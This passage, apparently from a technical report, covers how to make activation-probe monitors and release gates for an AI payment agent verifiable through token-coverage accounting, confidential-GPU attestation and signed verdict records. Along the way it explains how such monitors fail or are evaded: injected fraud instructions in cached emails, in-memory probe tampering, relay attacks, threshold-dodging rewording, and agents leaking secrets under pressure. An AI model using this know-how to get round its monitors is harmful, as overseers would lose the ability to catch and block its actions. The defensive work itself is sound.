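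If the manufacturer's payment had been the second request, its three rows would have included those of the third and fourth customers, and a probe reading the last row would have scored the fourth customer's prompt. The probe could then have returned a genuine pass for the wrong request. Dutch-voyage proposed counting only the uncached tokens. Another user tried the change and still got a single row for a repeated prompt, since correct counting cannot recover activations that the engine never computed.

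The remedy is to label every row of activations with its request and token position. DMI-Lib queues these labels in the order its copying operations run and later matches them to the data. vLLM's extraction feature saves the token IDs beside the activations, so the gate can compare them with the request's tokens and withhold a verdict if they differ. A gate needs DMI-Lib's default mode, which slows the model down when the buffer is filling up, because the best-effort mode skips some requests instead.

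Large models run on several GPUs. If the operator places different layers on different GPUs, only the GPU with layer 16 can supply the probe. If each GPU holds part of every vector, the score is a sum of partial results, and a missing part can change the verdict. Suppose a fraudulent payment has w·h = 4.0, with 2.7 from one GPU and 1.3 from the other. The full score is 4.0 − 3.1 = 0.9, which blocks the payment. With only the first GPU's part, the score is 2.7 − 3.1 = −0.4, and the payment passes. Yu and colleagues run a copy of DMI-Lib on every GPU and label each piece with its place in the whole. The probe should then produce no score until it has all the pieces. Some services process prompts on one group of machines and generate output on another, so a probe on only the second group would miss every prompt token.

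Speculative decoding produces activations for text that never appears in the output. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model proposes four tokens, vLLM's main model processes five for that request, the last token already chosen and the four guesses, and produces a row of activations for each. If it accepts two guesses, the last two rows belong to rejected text. A probe that reads the final row would then score a token that is not in the payment, and one that takes the maximum score across all rows could raise an alarm over rejected text. Whether these errors occur depends on how the operator wrote the probe. It should wait until the engine has decided which guesses to accept, then drop the rejected rows and remove their effect on any running result. vLLM's extraction feature uses the setting that would otherwise select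 a draft model, so it presumably cannot run alongside one and avoids the problem.

### Which tokens to read

A probe that reads the activations at the last prompt token gives a score before the model has written anything, so the operator can stop a bad call early. But the score can't reflect the account number, because the model hasn't chosen it yet. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a payment to the right account on one run and to a fraudster's on another, with the same score both times.

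If the model reasons in writing before it acts, a probe can read those tokens too, as well as the tool call itself. The rule for combining token scores matters more when the probe reads more tokens. Suppose ten tokens of a hidden instruction score 8 each and the other 3,390 tokens of the prompt score −2. The mean is −1.97, which passes, while the maximum is 8. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long texts and got better results by taking maximums instead.

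*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, October 2026) tested how much a probe can predict before an agent acts. Raghav gave an agent a secret, such as a password-like token for deploying software, and told the agent never to share it. A second agent then spent up to 20 rounds pressing the first to reveal it. The first agent leaked the secret in some runs and refused throughout in others. Raghav trained linear probes on the activations at the last prompt token of each call and set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in runs where nobody asked for the secret. To keep the comparison fair, the study measured how often a leaking call scored higher than a non-leaking call from the same scenario and round.

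On new runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe ranked calls correctly 98% of the time. At the chosen threshold, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of calls in runs where the agent never gave in. A commercial language-model monitor with no special training caught 10 of 38 at a similar flag rate. On the smaller gpt-oss-20b, a probe on the last prompt token ranked calls correctly 82% of the time. A probe that took the maximum score over the model's private reasoning ranked them correctly 91% of the time and caught 14 of 26 leaks.

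The Qwen probe detects leaks late. In the development runs, its ranking accuracy fell from 96% for the leaking call to 75% one call earlier, and its predictions of whether a run would ever end in a leak were close to chance. The probe also mostly detects that a disclosure is coming, whether or not the rules allow it. When the agent had just read the secret, the probe flagged at least 97% of disclosures, permitted or forbidden. A payment probe with the same flaw would flag legitimate payments along with fraudulent ones.

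Raghav obtained the study's activations by running saved prompts through the model again, so the results do not show how the probe would perform inside a live engine with caching and mixed batches. A simple word-counting classifier trained on the same calls ranked 96% of the Qwen pairs correctly. Where a text classifier does almost as well as a probe, an operator can use it and avoid the problems of reading activations. However, Raghav did not test reworded or encoded leaks, where a probe might have more of an advantage.

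### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of the required tokens that the probe actually read. If S is the set of token positions that the manifest requires for a call, and R is the set of positions that contributed to the score, then

coverage = |R ∩ S| / |S|

where the bars mean the number of positions in a set. Because the formula counts positions, padding and rejected draft tokens do not raise the figure, and a token that the engine processes twice counts once.

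Suppose the payment agent used a probe that takes the maximum score over the whole prompt. The prompt has 3,400 tokens. The first 3,000 come from the cache and include an old email in which a fraudster hid an instruction, with a highest token score of 2.3. The new email supplies the other 400 tokens, whose highest score is −0.8. A naive hook reads only the new tokens and passes the payment at −0.8. Its coverage is 400/3,400, or 11.8%. If the system had stored the probe's running maximum with the cached tokens, it would compare 2.3 with −0.8, keep 2.3 and block the payment, with a coverage of 100%. (The round numbers assume a cache that works token by token. vLLM reuses only full blocks, by default of 16 tokens, so it would take 2,992 tokens from the cache and compute 408.)

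The gate cannot rely on an earlier call having scored the old email. The engine may have processed the email before the operator installed the probe, or the gate may have blocked the earlier call and left the email in the conversation.

The verdict record should use ranges to show which positions were required and which were read. Here it would list positions 1 to 3,400 as required, 1 to 3,000 as read from stored results, and 3,001 to 3,400 as read directly. It would also include a hash of the prompt's tokens. The list of required positions has to come from the full token sequence that the scheduler received. If the hook supplied the list, it would report 400 tokens required and 400 read, and coverage would be 100%.

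The gate should treat anything below full coverage as a missing verdict. At 99%, 34 of the 3,400 tokens could go unread, which is enough to hold a short instruction to change an account number. A probe that reads only the last token of the call has a single required position, so its coverage is either 0% or 100%. If a service streams its output, the record can't be completed until the final token, and by then the user may have seen most of the text. The manifest should list the counting code with the gate code, because anyone who could change the counting code could write 100% into every record.

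## Proving what was loaded with confidential hardware

An operator could publish a careful manifest and correct coverage code, then run different software. To rule this out, the operator can run the payment agent in a confidential virtual machine and give outsiders evidence of what the machine loaded. Each piece of software adds to this evidence by measuring the next one before starting it. The relying party has to trust the hardware but can check the software loaded on it.

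### From power-on to a measured virtual machine

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are technologies for confidential virtual machines, and the evidence for both starts with the physical processor. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels of attestation. The lowest ties a signing key to a genuine processor in a known configuration, and the second covers the firmware that protects memory and starts virtual machines. A genuine report can come from firmware with a known weakness, so whoever checks the report should also require a minimum firmware version.

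The host's hypervisor then creates the virtual machine from an image, a file that contains its operating system and programs. The operator controls the hypervisor and can choose any image, but the measurement reflects that choice. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a design for clusters of confidential machines in which the measurement covers the firmware, kernel, initial file system and programs.

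On Intel's hardware, a small trusted program called the TDX module hashes the first contents of the virtual machine into a register that nobody can change afterwards. The firmware inside the machine then measures the kernel and the start-up command into runtime measurement registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice to these registers. It can only extend them:

new value = Hash(old value ‖ new measurement)

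where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. Because the old value goes into the hash, nobody can remove or reorder earlier measurements without restarting the machine. An outsider recomputes the chain from a log of the measurements and checks that it ends at the same value. SEV-SNP has a launch measurement but no runtime registers, so systems that need later entries usually add a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip in most PCs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explains that each virtual machine gets its own isolated instance, with similar registers called PCRs.

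To obtain a TDX report, software in the virtual machine passes the TDX module up to 64 bytes of its own data. According to *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), the processor then computes a checksum over the measurements and the caller's data, using a secret key that no software can read. The hypervisor carries the result to Intel's quoting enclave, a separate TEE, which verifies the checksum and signs the quote. If the hypervisor changes a byte on the way, the enclave does not sign the quote.

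### What the GPU's report covers

The activations and the model's weights are in GPU memory nearly all the time, and the processor's protection does not cover that memory. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100, have their own confidential mode and produce their own reports. Nvidia publishes few details of the design, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages.

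During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU. When the GPU starts, it checks the signatures on its firmware, then combines its secret with measurements of that firmware to derive the key it uses to sign its reports. Software in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that ends at Nvidia's root certificate. The software replaces the root with its own copy, in case a tampered driver has supplied a false one, and checks with Nvidia whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.

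The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The software compares these hashes with signed reference values that Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware version. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to a state called READY. For the payment agent, the measured start-up code must control this switch and leave the GPU unused if any check fails.

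None of the records covers the model. The GPU produces its report before the virtual machine sends it any weights, so the report would be identical whether the probe's bias b was −3.1 or −100. The report also doesn't cover kernels, the small GPU programs that do the model's arithmetic. Evidence of which weights, probe and kernels were loaded has to come from measured software in the virtual machine.

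| What the relying party wants to know | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| The processor is genuine and isolates the virtual machine | Processor's report |
| The virtual machine started the approved image | Launch measurement and runtime registers |
| The GPU is genuine, with approved firmware, in confidential mode | GPU's report |
| The GPU received the approved weights and probe | Loading program in the measured image |
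| The GPU runs the approved kernels | Measured image, if it contains the kernels or the compiler that generates them |
| The probe is still in place an hour later | None of these on its own |

Gu and colleagues also examined the data that passes between the virtual machine and the GPU through memory the host can read. On the path for management commands, the driver encrypts the commands but leaves queue positions and other metadata exposed. An attacker on the host could use this metadata to repeat, reorder or skip commands. On the path that carries the model's work, the researchers could not establish whether the protection is complete, because part of Nvidia's CUDA software is closed source. They also scanned about four million register locations on the GPU and found 1,042 that still returned values to the host in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what most of the GPU's registers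 do. These findings are reasons for caution, but the study did not demonstrate a way to change a model or a probe.

### Loading the model and the probe

The loading program, or loader, is part of the measured image. The operator stores the weights encrypted, and a key service holds the key. The payment agent could then start up as follows.

1. The key service sends a nonce, n. The loader generates a new key pair inside the virtual machine, with public key K.

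2. The loader requests the GPU's report and checks it.

3. The loader reads the probe manifest and checks its signature, version and expiry date.

4. It copies the probe file and the encrypted weights into protected memory, hashes the copies and compares them with the manifest. If one of them differs, it stops.

5. It extends a runtime register with the hash of the manifest and of each file, then requests a report from the processor. The caller's data is d = Hash(n ‖ K ‖ M ‖ G), where M is the hash of the manifest and G the hash of the GPU's report.

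6. The key service checks the whole package. If everything matches, it encrypts the weight key so that only the holder of K's private half can read it.

7. The loader decrypts the weights, hashes them again, compares them with the manifest and moves them to the GPU. Only then does the agent accept requests.

The manifest also needs the hash of the encrypted weights, because the loader cannot read the weights themselves at step 4.

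Including K in the report prevents a relay attack, in which an operator with one honest machine and one without a probe shows the manufacturer the honest machine's report and sends the payments to the other. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, covers this attack in its draft standard, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). The draft also requires the GPU's nonce to be computable from the same inputs as the processor's. For the payment agent, the GPU's nonce could be a hash of n and K, which would stop the operator from pairing one machine's processor report with an old report from another machine's GPU. If the machine has eight GPUs, all eight have to pass.

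Spina and colleagues recommend authenticated encryption for the weights instead of hashing at start-up. Decryption detects any change to the encrypted file, and they consider this equivalent to a hash. It is weaker for a probe because it shows only that someone with the key produced the file. An insider with the key could encrypt a retrained model that evades the probe. The second hash in step 7 detects this and adds about eleven seconds to each start.

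The operator probably has an unencrypted copy of the weights from training, and nothing prevents it from running that copy elsewhere without the probe. Withholding the decryption key therefore mainly restricts people without a copy, such as a cloud provider's staff.

### Who checks the evidence

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), usually cited as RFC 9334, gives these parties common names and defines their roles. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, and it does not prescribe a protocol.

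| Role | Task | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The virtual machine and its GPU |
| Endorser | Confirms that the hardware can produce honest evidence | Intel and Nvidia, through their certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | Nvidia for the GPU, the operator for the image and manifest |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values and issues a result | Software run by the auditor |
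| Relying party | Acts on the result | The key service, the manufacturer, the release gate |

Birkholz and colleagues call a system with several attesters a composite device. One of them, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others and presents it together with its own. In the payment agent, the virtual machine is the lead attester and collects the GPU's evidence. Birkholz and colleagues also list releasing the key for an encrypted machine-learning model as a use of the architecture.

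A relying party can get the verifier's result in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result (the passport) and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and waits for the result. The attester can use one passport with many relying parties, and the verifier doesn't have to be reachable for every request. But a machine that goes wrong after receiving its passport can keep using it until it expires. With a background check, the relying party can require new evidence at any time.

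Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that uses both and runs the company's language models in confidential virtual machines. The customer installs a small program, the proxy, which checks the machine before sending it any data. On AMD hardware, the service uses a background check. The proxy sends a nonce, receives the raw evidence and compares it with a signed policy. This makes the proxy both verifier and relying party, which RFC 9334 allows, but it still relies on an online Nvidia service to compare the GPU's measurements with the reference values.

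On Intel hardware, the service uses a passport, which is a token that Intel Trust Authority issues after checking the evidence. The token is valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks Intel's signature on it. The customer must therefore trust Intel to run the checking service correctly as well as to make sound chips. Spina and colleagues ask operators to disclose this kind of dependence for each piece of evidence, because some customers will accept it and others will not.

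In both cases the proxy encrypts each request with a key that the attestation report covers. This keeps the request tied to the attested machine even when it passes through a load balancer, which distributes traffic among machines. If the proxy relied on ordinary web encryption and the load balancer decrypted the traffic, the customer would have a secure connection to the load balancer but no proof of what was behind it.

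### PAL*M, a working system for language models

Chantasantitam and colleagues built a full chain of this kind on Intel TDX and an H100. Their system lets a model's owner prove how they trained, changed or used the model without revealing its weights. Each request names an operation and includes a challenge as the nonce. The measured virtual machine reads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. The operation, the challenge and both sets of hashes then go into the caller's data for the processor's report. If the operation used the GPU, the evidence also includes the GPU's attestation token.

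The hashes depend on the operation. For quantisation, they cover the original model, the quantised model, the tokenizer, the settings and the type of conversion. An operator could use this to show that its 4-bit model came from the approved 16-bit one. For a chat session, they cover the model, the tokenizer, the latest query q, the response r and the full history of the conversation. The evidence then supports the statement

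r = M(T(H ‖ q))

where M is the model, T the tokenizer and H the earlier part of the conversation. Including H would matter for the payment agent, since the fraudster's instruction may be in an email from several messages ago.

Training data needs a different method, because it may not fit into protected memory and training programs read it in random order. The system hashes each record together with its position in the dataset at the moment of reading, and multiplies the results in a finite field:

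h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × h(d₃ ‖ 3) × …

Shuffling the records doesn't change the product, but replacing or altering one does. Each record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds.

The system has no operation for activation probes, but its designers made it easy to add new measuring scripts. A version for the payment agent would also hash the probe, the manifest and the score.

PAL*M's overhead is below 11% for common operations, according to the paper's abstract. Training, fine-tuning and quantisation measured 5.6% or less, but a chat session of 50 prompts reached 11.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.8% and 6.7% for the other two models. These figures are shares of the total running time. The Llama session took 256 seconds with PAL*M and 227 seconds without it, so PAL*M made it about 13% longer. The baseline already ran on TDX, so none of these figures includes the overhead of the confidential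 hardware itself.

For a single prompt, the running time with Llama rose from 15 to 43 seconds. Hashing took 27 seconds, nearly all of it for the 15-gigabyte model, while producing the reports took less than one second. The payment agent would avoid most of this delay because it hashes the weights only at start-up.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol's design. They used it to confirm that, in their model, an attacker who controls the host and the network cannot forge or replay evidence, or swap the inputs, without the verifier detecting it. The proof covers only the design, so a bug in the Python code could still break this guarantee. It also leaves out physical attacks.

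It also leaves out the host assigning a different GPU to the virtual machine. The model treats the machine and its GPU as one unit because it assumes they exchange keys before the machine launches. But Gu and colleagues found that the driver inside the virtual machine starts this exchange, and the driver can only run after launch. They also assume that a hostile host can detach and reassign GPUs. It would be sensible for the payment agent's loader to check the GPU again whenever the driver opens a new session.

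### The cost on current GPUs

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8% in tokens per second on the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares runs with and without confidential mode on one machine with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for a company that develops confidential computing systems. They found a loss of about 1% to 3% with a well-configured engine, but often 30% to 40% with standard versions of the engines.

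Most of the difference comes from a fixed delay of about 12 microseconds that confidential mode adds to each operation the processor sends to the GPU. vLLM sent about 185 such operations for each decode step of a 9-billion-parameter model, which adds about 2.3 milliseconds per step. Its output fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second with a small batch. Asad and Grunseid expect a smaller loss with larger batches, because the added delay stays the same while the step gets longer. The other main source of delay is encrypting traffic between GPUs, which an 8-billion-parameter model on a single GPU avoids.

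Confidential mode makes it more important how the probe is attached. A Python hook requires running the engine in eager mode, which is slow even without confidential mode, and with it vLLM generated only 127 tokens per second. A linear probe that needs three separate GPU operations would add about 36 microseconds per step, while the same probe inside a recorded CUDA graph would add almost nothing. Computing the score on the GPU and sending back one number is also better than copying activations to the CPU, since each copy has to be encrypted and may make the GPU wait.

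Nvidia blocks its profiler from tracing GPU operations in confidential mode because traces could reveal protected data. To see the probe's operation run, an engineer has to use a test machine with confidential mode off or rely on the probe's own output. The benchmark did not measure attestation or start-up time.

### An hour after launch

Suppose the payment agent starts at nine o'clock with every check working correctly. At ten, somebody exploits a bug in the serving engine and changes b to −100 in memory. The launch measurement still has the expected value, because the hardware computed it at nine. A relying party that sends a new nonce at eleven will get a new signature over the old value.

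Cohere's documentation states that its repeated checks reflect the machine's current state, unlike a one-time check. New evidence shows that the machine is still running and has not restarted with another image, but it cannot reveal a change in memory unless something has measured that memory again. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* describes launch-only evidence as limiting for the same reason, since a full virtual machine loads drivers and programs long after it starts.

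One remedy is to lock down the image so that there are few ways to change the running system. Such an image has no remote login, no command shell and no means of installing software. Its program files are on a read-only disk protected by a Merkle tree, and the kernel checks each block against the tree as it reads it. The tree's root hash is part of the measured start-up command. In the C8s design, a measured component also rejects any packaged program whose hash is not on a signed list, even if the cluster's control software requests it. But engineers cannot log in to a locked-down image to investigate a fault. They have to build a new image, which has a new measurement.

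A locked-down image can still contain bugs. Chrapek and colleagues point out that TDX requires users to trust the virtual machine's whole operating system and its services, so each component the operator leaves out is one less to attack.

The runtime registers can record what the machine loads after launch. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) supports this. *PDRIMA* (2025) explains that IMA hashes files when programs run or read them, according to a policy, and can extend each hash into a TPM register. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a server proves which script it loaded by presenting IMA's log, the register value and a signed quote from the TPM. For a confidential virtual machine, the paper considers a virtual TPM isolated from both the hypervisor and the machine's own operating system, so that neither can rewrite the register. If someone replaced the payment probe's file at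 ten and made the service reload it, the new hash would appear in the log, and restoring the old file afterwards would not remove the entry.

But IMA has gaps. *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites an experiment with Keylime, an open-source system that checks IMA logs continuously. Unexpected operating system updates set off false alarms, and the experimenters found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. A locked-down image should prevent the false alarms, since it never updates in place. IMA would still miss the change at ten o'clock, because it measures files and that change did not involve one.

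To detect that change, a program has to hash the probe again in memory. A linear probe's 8 kilobytes take about five microseconds to hash at the speed assumed earlier, so the system could do this for every payment. Rehashing the model's weights is practical only every hour or so. The hashing program also runs in the same virtual machine as the attacker, so an attacker who has taken over the kernel may be able to give it a clean copy of the probe while the GPU uses another.

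### MITRE's framework for continuous attestation

Spina and colleagues combine several of these methods into a schedule of repeated checks. Their draft, written with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary, divides the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the processor, the GPU and their firmware. The image layer covers the software and model files. The runtime layer covers what the machine does after launch. This evidence includes IMA's records, the programs and network connections that start, and hashes of kernel tables that attackers often modify.

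A component inside the TEE, or next to it at a higher privilege level, compares the evidence with the expected values every 60 seconds by default. It sends out only a signed result of pass, alert or fail. This keeps private data in the machine and avoids exporting gigabytes of kernel memory every minute, but the manufacturer cannot repeat the comparison and has to rely on the measurement of the component that ran it. Each result has a number that must be higher than the last, so nobody can resend an old pass. If no evidence arrives for twice the interval, or two minutes by default, the result becomes a fail. After a restart, the machine has to prove everything again.

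The framework covers guardrail settings, such as filter rules and system prompts, but does not mention activation probes. It calls for hashing these settings when they are loaded and recommends keeping them in separate files, so that a change to them is visible on its own. A probe's weights and threshold fit the description of guardrail settings. The framework also lets only the platform's vendor set the expected values for the kernel and the monitoring programs, so customers who deploy software on the platform cannot override them. In the payment example, the auditor could control the expected probe and threshold in the same way, so that an operator's engineer could not approve a replacement alone.

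Spina and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel checks they list do not detect some standard Linux mechanisms for redirecting a function while the system runs. They also acknowledge that IMA may miss code that a program generates or downloads while running, as AI services written in Python often do. This code could include GPU kernels that the engine compiles at start-up. The operator can reduce this gap by compiling them in advance and putting them in the measured image.

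Someone could also disable the probe just after a check, leaving the agent able to make payments for up to a minute before the next one. The gate could hold each payment until a later check has passed, and a supplier would hardly notice the delay. This would still miss an attacker who changed the probe in memory and restored it between two checks, so hashing the probe for each payment is better where practical.

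When a check fails, the framework calls for withdrawing trust immediately, for example by cutting off the machine's access to the key service. This does not stop the payment agent's model, because the machine already has the decrypted weights in memory and can run until somebody switches it off. The release gate therefore also has to receive the failed result and stop accepting verdicts from that machine.

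## Signing a verdict for one particular action

Attestation can show which model and probe the payment agent's machine loaded, but the launch measurement contains nothing about individual payments. The measured software therefore has to issue a verdict record for each proposed payment. This is a signed statement that ties one verdict to one input, one proposed action and one probe manifest. The main design question is what the signature has to cover.

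### The fields of a verdict record

If the signature leaves a fact out, somebody can misstate that fact later. A record for the 4,800-euro payment could contain these fields:

| Field | Entry | False claim it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Record type | Payment verdict, format 1 | "This signature is a verdict", about a signature on something else |
| Manifest hash | Hash of version 7 | "The approved probe and threshold gave this verdict" |
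| Input hash | Hash of all the prompt's tokens | "The agent was answering this email" |
| Action hash | Hash of the complete tool call | "This pass covers 48,000 euros" |
| Score and verdict | −1.2, pass | "The probe passed it", about a payment that it blocked |
| Token coverage | 1 position required, 1 read | "The probe read everything it had to" |
| Nonce | Random value from the release gate | "This pass is new", about last Monday's |
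| Sequence number | 1,042 | "These are all the verdicts" |
| Time | 10:02:11 | "The verdict came before the payment" |
| Expiry | 10:02:41 | "Yesterday's pass still applies" |

Several proposed receipt formats for AI agents contain some of these fields. In *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025), software around the agent signs a hash of each tool call's arguments, a hash of the result and the time. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes receipts that also give the type of action and whether it succeeded. *AIR v1* (2026), an individual's draft for an IETF standard, describes a receipt for one model run inside a TEE, with hashes of the model, the input and the output. A receipt for a probe also needs the manifest hash and the coverage, because the model, input and output could be the same even if the probe was lenient or read the wrong tokens.

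The action hash has to cover every argument that affects the outcome. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a current IETF draft on agent identity requires audit logs to include the requested action but doesn't require them to include arguments such as the recipient. A log that met only this minimum would show that the agent made a transfer, but not who got the money.

The model writes its call as text, which a parser turns into an account number and an amount. If the parser ran outside the measured software, somebody could pair a genuine score for one call with the hash of another. The measured code should therefore take the finished token sequence, score it, parse the call and compute both hashes itself.

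The input includes the operator's private instructions to the agent, which the manufacturer may not be allowed to see. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, the owner of a private prompt publishes a commitment to it, and others check the signed hash against the commitment. The payment agent could hash its instructions and the conversation separately, so the manufacturer can recompute the hash of the part it knows.

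A hash can also reveal the action it is meant to hide. Wang and Tian (2026) note in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that anyone who can narrow the hidden message down to a few candidates can hash each one and see which matches. For example, a competitor who knew every detail of a payment except the amount could try all million possible amounts up to 10,000 euros, counted in cents, in about a second. Adding a long random number (a salt) to the action before hashing prevents this, as long as only the relying party receives the salt.

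If the record includes the score, an auditor can repeat the comparison with the threshold and see how close a payment came to it. But a fraudster who saw exact scores could reword an email until its score fell below the threshold. Copies shared beyond the operator and auditor can therefore give only the verdict and a salted hash of the score. The operator can later reveal the score and salt to prove what the score was.

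The time field deserves the least trust, because the operator may be able to influence the machine's clock. A related problem is that a thief who steals a signing key can backdate receipts to before the theft. Figuera handles this by relying on the time at which a public log received each receipt. The release gate can use a simpler method based on when it sent the nonce and when the record arrived, because the TEE must have signed the record between those two moments, whatever timestamp it contains.

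### Writing the action in one agreed form

Agents usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format with named fields. The same content can be written in JSON in many ways. For example, `{"amount": 4800, "currency": "EUR"}` and `{"currency":"EUR","amount":4.8e3}` describe the same payment but have different hashes. If the TEE hashed one form and the gate hashed the other, the gate would block a legitimate payment.

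Both sides therefore need to serialise the action (turn it into bytes) by the same rules. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a design for signing the replies of language-model services, uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a standard that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the way numbers are written.

Giving two different payments the same hash is more dangerous, because a pass for one would cover the other. This could happen if a programmer joins the account number and the amount before hashing. Account 1234 with 5,600 euros and account 12345 with 600 euros would both become 12345600. Canonical JSON separates the values, but it treats numbers as 64-bit floating-point values, which cannot represent every whole number above 2⁵³. Invoice numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 would therefore come out the same. Wang and Tian write exact decimal amounts as text, which is sensible for account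 and invoice numbers too.

A call could also contain the amount twice, first as 4,800 and then as 48,000. Some programs would use the first value and others the last, so the gate and the bank might read different amounts from the same bytes. Guan's design rejects objects with repeated field names. When it signs only selected fields, it also lists any of those fields that are absent, so that a later program cannot add one unnoticed. It puts a type tag at the start of each object before hashing, and the record type in the table above serves as this tag.

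### The operator's key and a key made inside the TEE

An operator with an ordinary signing key can put false values in all ten fields and sign the result, just as it could sign a false log line. Figuera surveyed receipt schemes for agents and found that most leave the key with the agent, its platform or a gateway the operator runs.

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system of this kind. The system protects its log with HMAC, a keyed hash, and relies on a trusted operator to hold the key. Checking an HMAC requires the same secret key as creating one, so an auditor given the key to check entries could also forge them.

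The operator can avoid this by never having the key. When the machine starts, the measured software generates a signing key pair in protected memory and keeps the private half there. The public half goes into the caller's data of the attestation report. The payment agent's loader already does this with K, the key that receives the decryption key for the weights. Wang and Tian use separate keys for encryption and signing, so the payment agent needs another public key, S:

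d = Hash(n ‖ K ‖ S ‖ M ‖ G)

As before, n is the nonce, M the hash of the manifest and G the hash of the GPU's report. The software then signs every verdict record with the private half of S. Phala's *Confidential AI API* describes a commercial service that signs its models' outputs in the same way.

A valid signature now shows that the measured code produced the record, provided that code signs only verdicts it has computed. If it signed whatever other programs on the machine sent it, any of them could get a valid signature on a false verdict. Attestation cannot rule this out, so the auditor has to check the source code for this flaw.

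### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues built a working system that requests a new attestation report for each reply instead of using a signing key. The measured program, which they call the wrapper, is a complete enclave image with a small Linux kernel and a start-up script. The script isolates the network, starts the system's own proxies, registers the guardrail and runs the open-source agent OpenClaw. The agent can reach a language model only through a local server inside the enclave, which forwards requests to GPT-5.1 and applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs.

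Each report contains the commitment d = Hash(x, r) described earlier. The user's checks caught every simulated attack. This confirms that the implementation performs them correctly, but the simulations did not cover attacks on the TEE itself or bugs in the wrapper.

Jin and colleagues also compared the running times of two guardrails with and without the enclave. The guardrails were Llama Guard 3, which checks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks factual claims by searching the web.

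| Step | In the enclave | Without it | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Reply in the content-safety test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Reply in the factual test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

The paper attributes the overhead to encryption and network proxies. The percentages are rough because every model call went to an outside service and the times varied a lot. For example, the 2.83-second average has a standard deviation of 1.66 seconds. Creating a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

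A Nitro enclave keeps its whole system in memory, so it needed a larger machine, which costs 19.2 cents an hour. That is 18.5 times the price of a typical machine for running the agent without an enclave, a difference of about $130 a month.

In the version for the chat service Telegram, d covers only the reply. In the published example, a user asks whether to put 20,000 dollars of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and the agent advises against it. The report proves that the advice came from the guarded agent, but the same advice and report would also pass verification if someone presented them as the answer to a different question. A payment record with this gap would not show which email led to the payment.

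Even the full formula, Hash(x, r), has no nonce. If the manufacturer's agent receives the same request twice and writes the same call, d is identical both times, so d alone is not enough to tell a new payment from a replay. The platform could supply the nonce, since AWS, Amazon's cloud division, offers optional fields for a nonce and a public key in these reports.

Jin and colleagues warn that this is not proof of safety. They describe a financial news agent whose developer has found a way around the guardrail, so the agent can present valid proof and still mislead its users. They recommend that users demand proof only for guardrails that research and adversarial testing have shown to be good.

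### What changes when the monitor reads activations

Llama Guard ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper sent it text through OpenRouter, a commercial service that provides access to many models. The proof therefore shows that the measured code called a specified service and applied its answer, but not which weights produced the answer. Jin and colleagues let the user decide whether to trust the service.

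This arrangement works for a guardrail that needs only text, but a probe needs activations, which a text-only service does not return. The payment agent's model therefore has to run inside the protected hardware, on a GPU in confidential mode, with the probe attached inside the serving engine. Auditors then have to check the entire engine and its GPU programs, rather than a wrapper and some proxies. The record has to cover the manifest and the token positions as well as x and r.

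The 18.5-fold overhead does not apply here because it comes from comparing two small machines without GPUs. The losses of 1% to 8% on well-configured H100 and B200 GPUs are a better guide. The extra work gives the relying party evidence about the monitor's own weights, which a guardrail behind an outside service cannot provide.

### A report for each action or a report for the key

At 97.8 milliseconds each, a source that creates reports one after another can produce 1/0.0978, or about 10.2 a second. A service with 1,000 actions a second would need 1,000 × 0.0978, or about 98 such sources working in parallel. The alternative is one report that certifies the key S, followed by an ordinary signature for each verdict. In *KNOX*, which does this on Intel hardware, a report took about 4 milliseconds and a signature about 0.1. At that speed one signer can handle some 10,000 verdicts a second. (With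 4-millisecond reports, 1,000 actions a second would need only four sources, so the case for a signing key depends on the hardware.)

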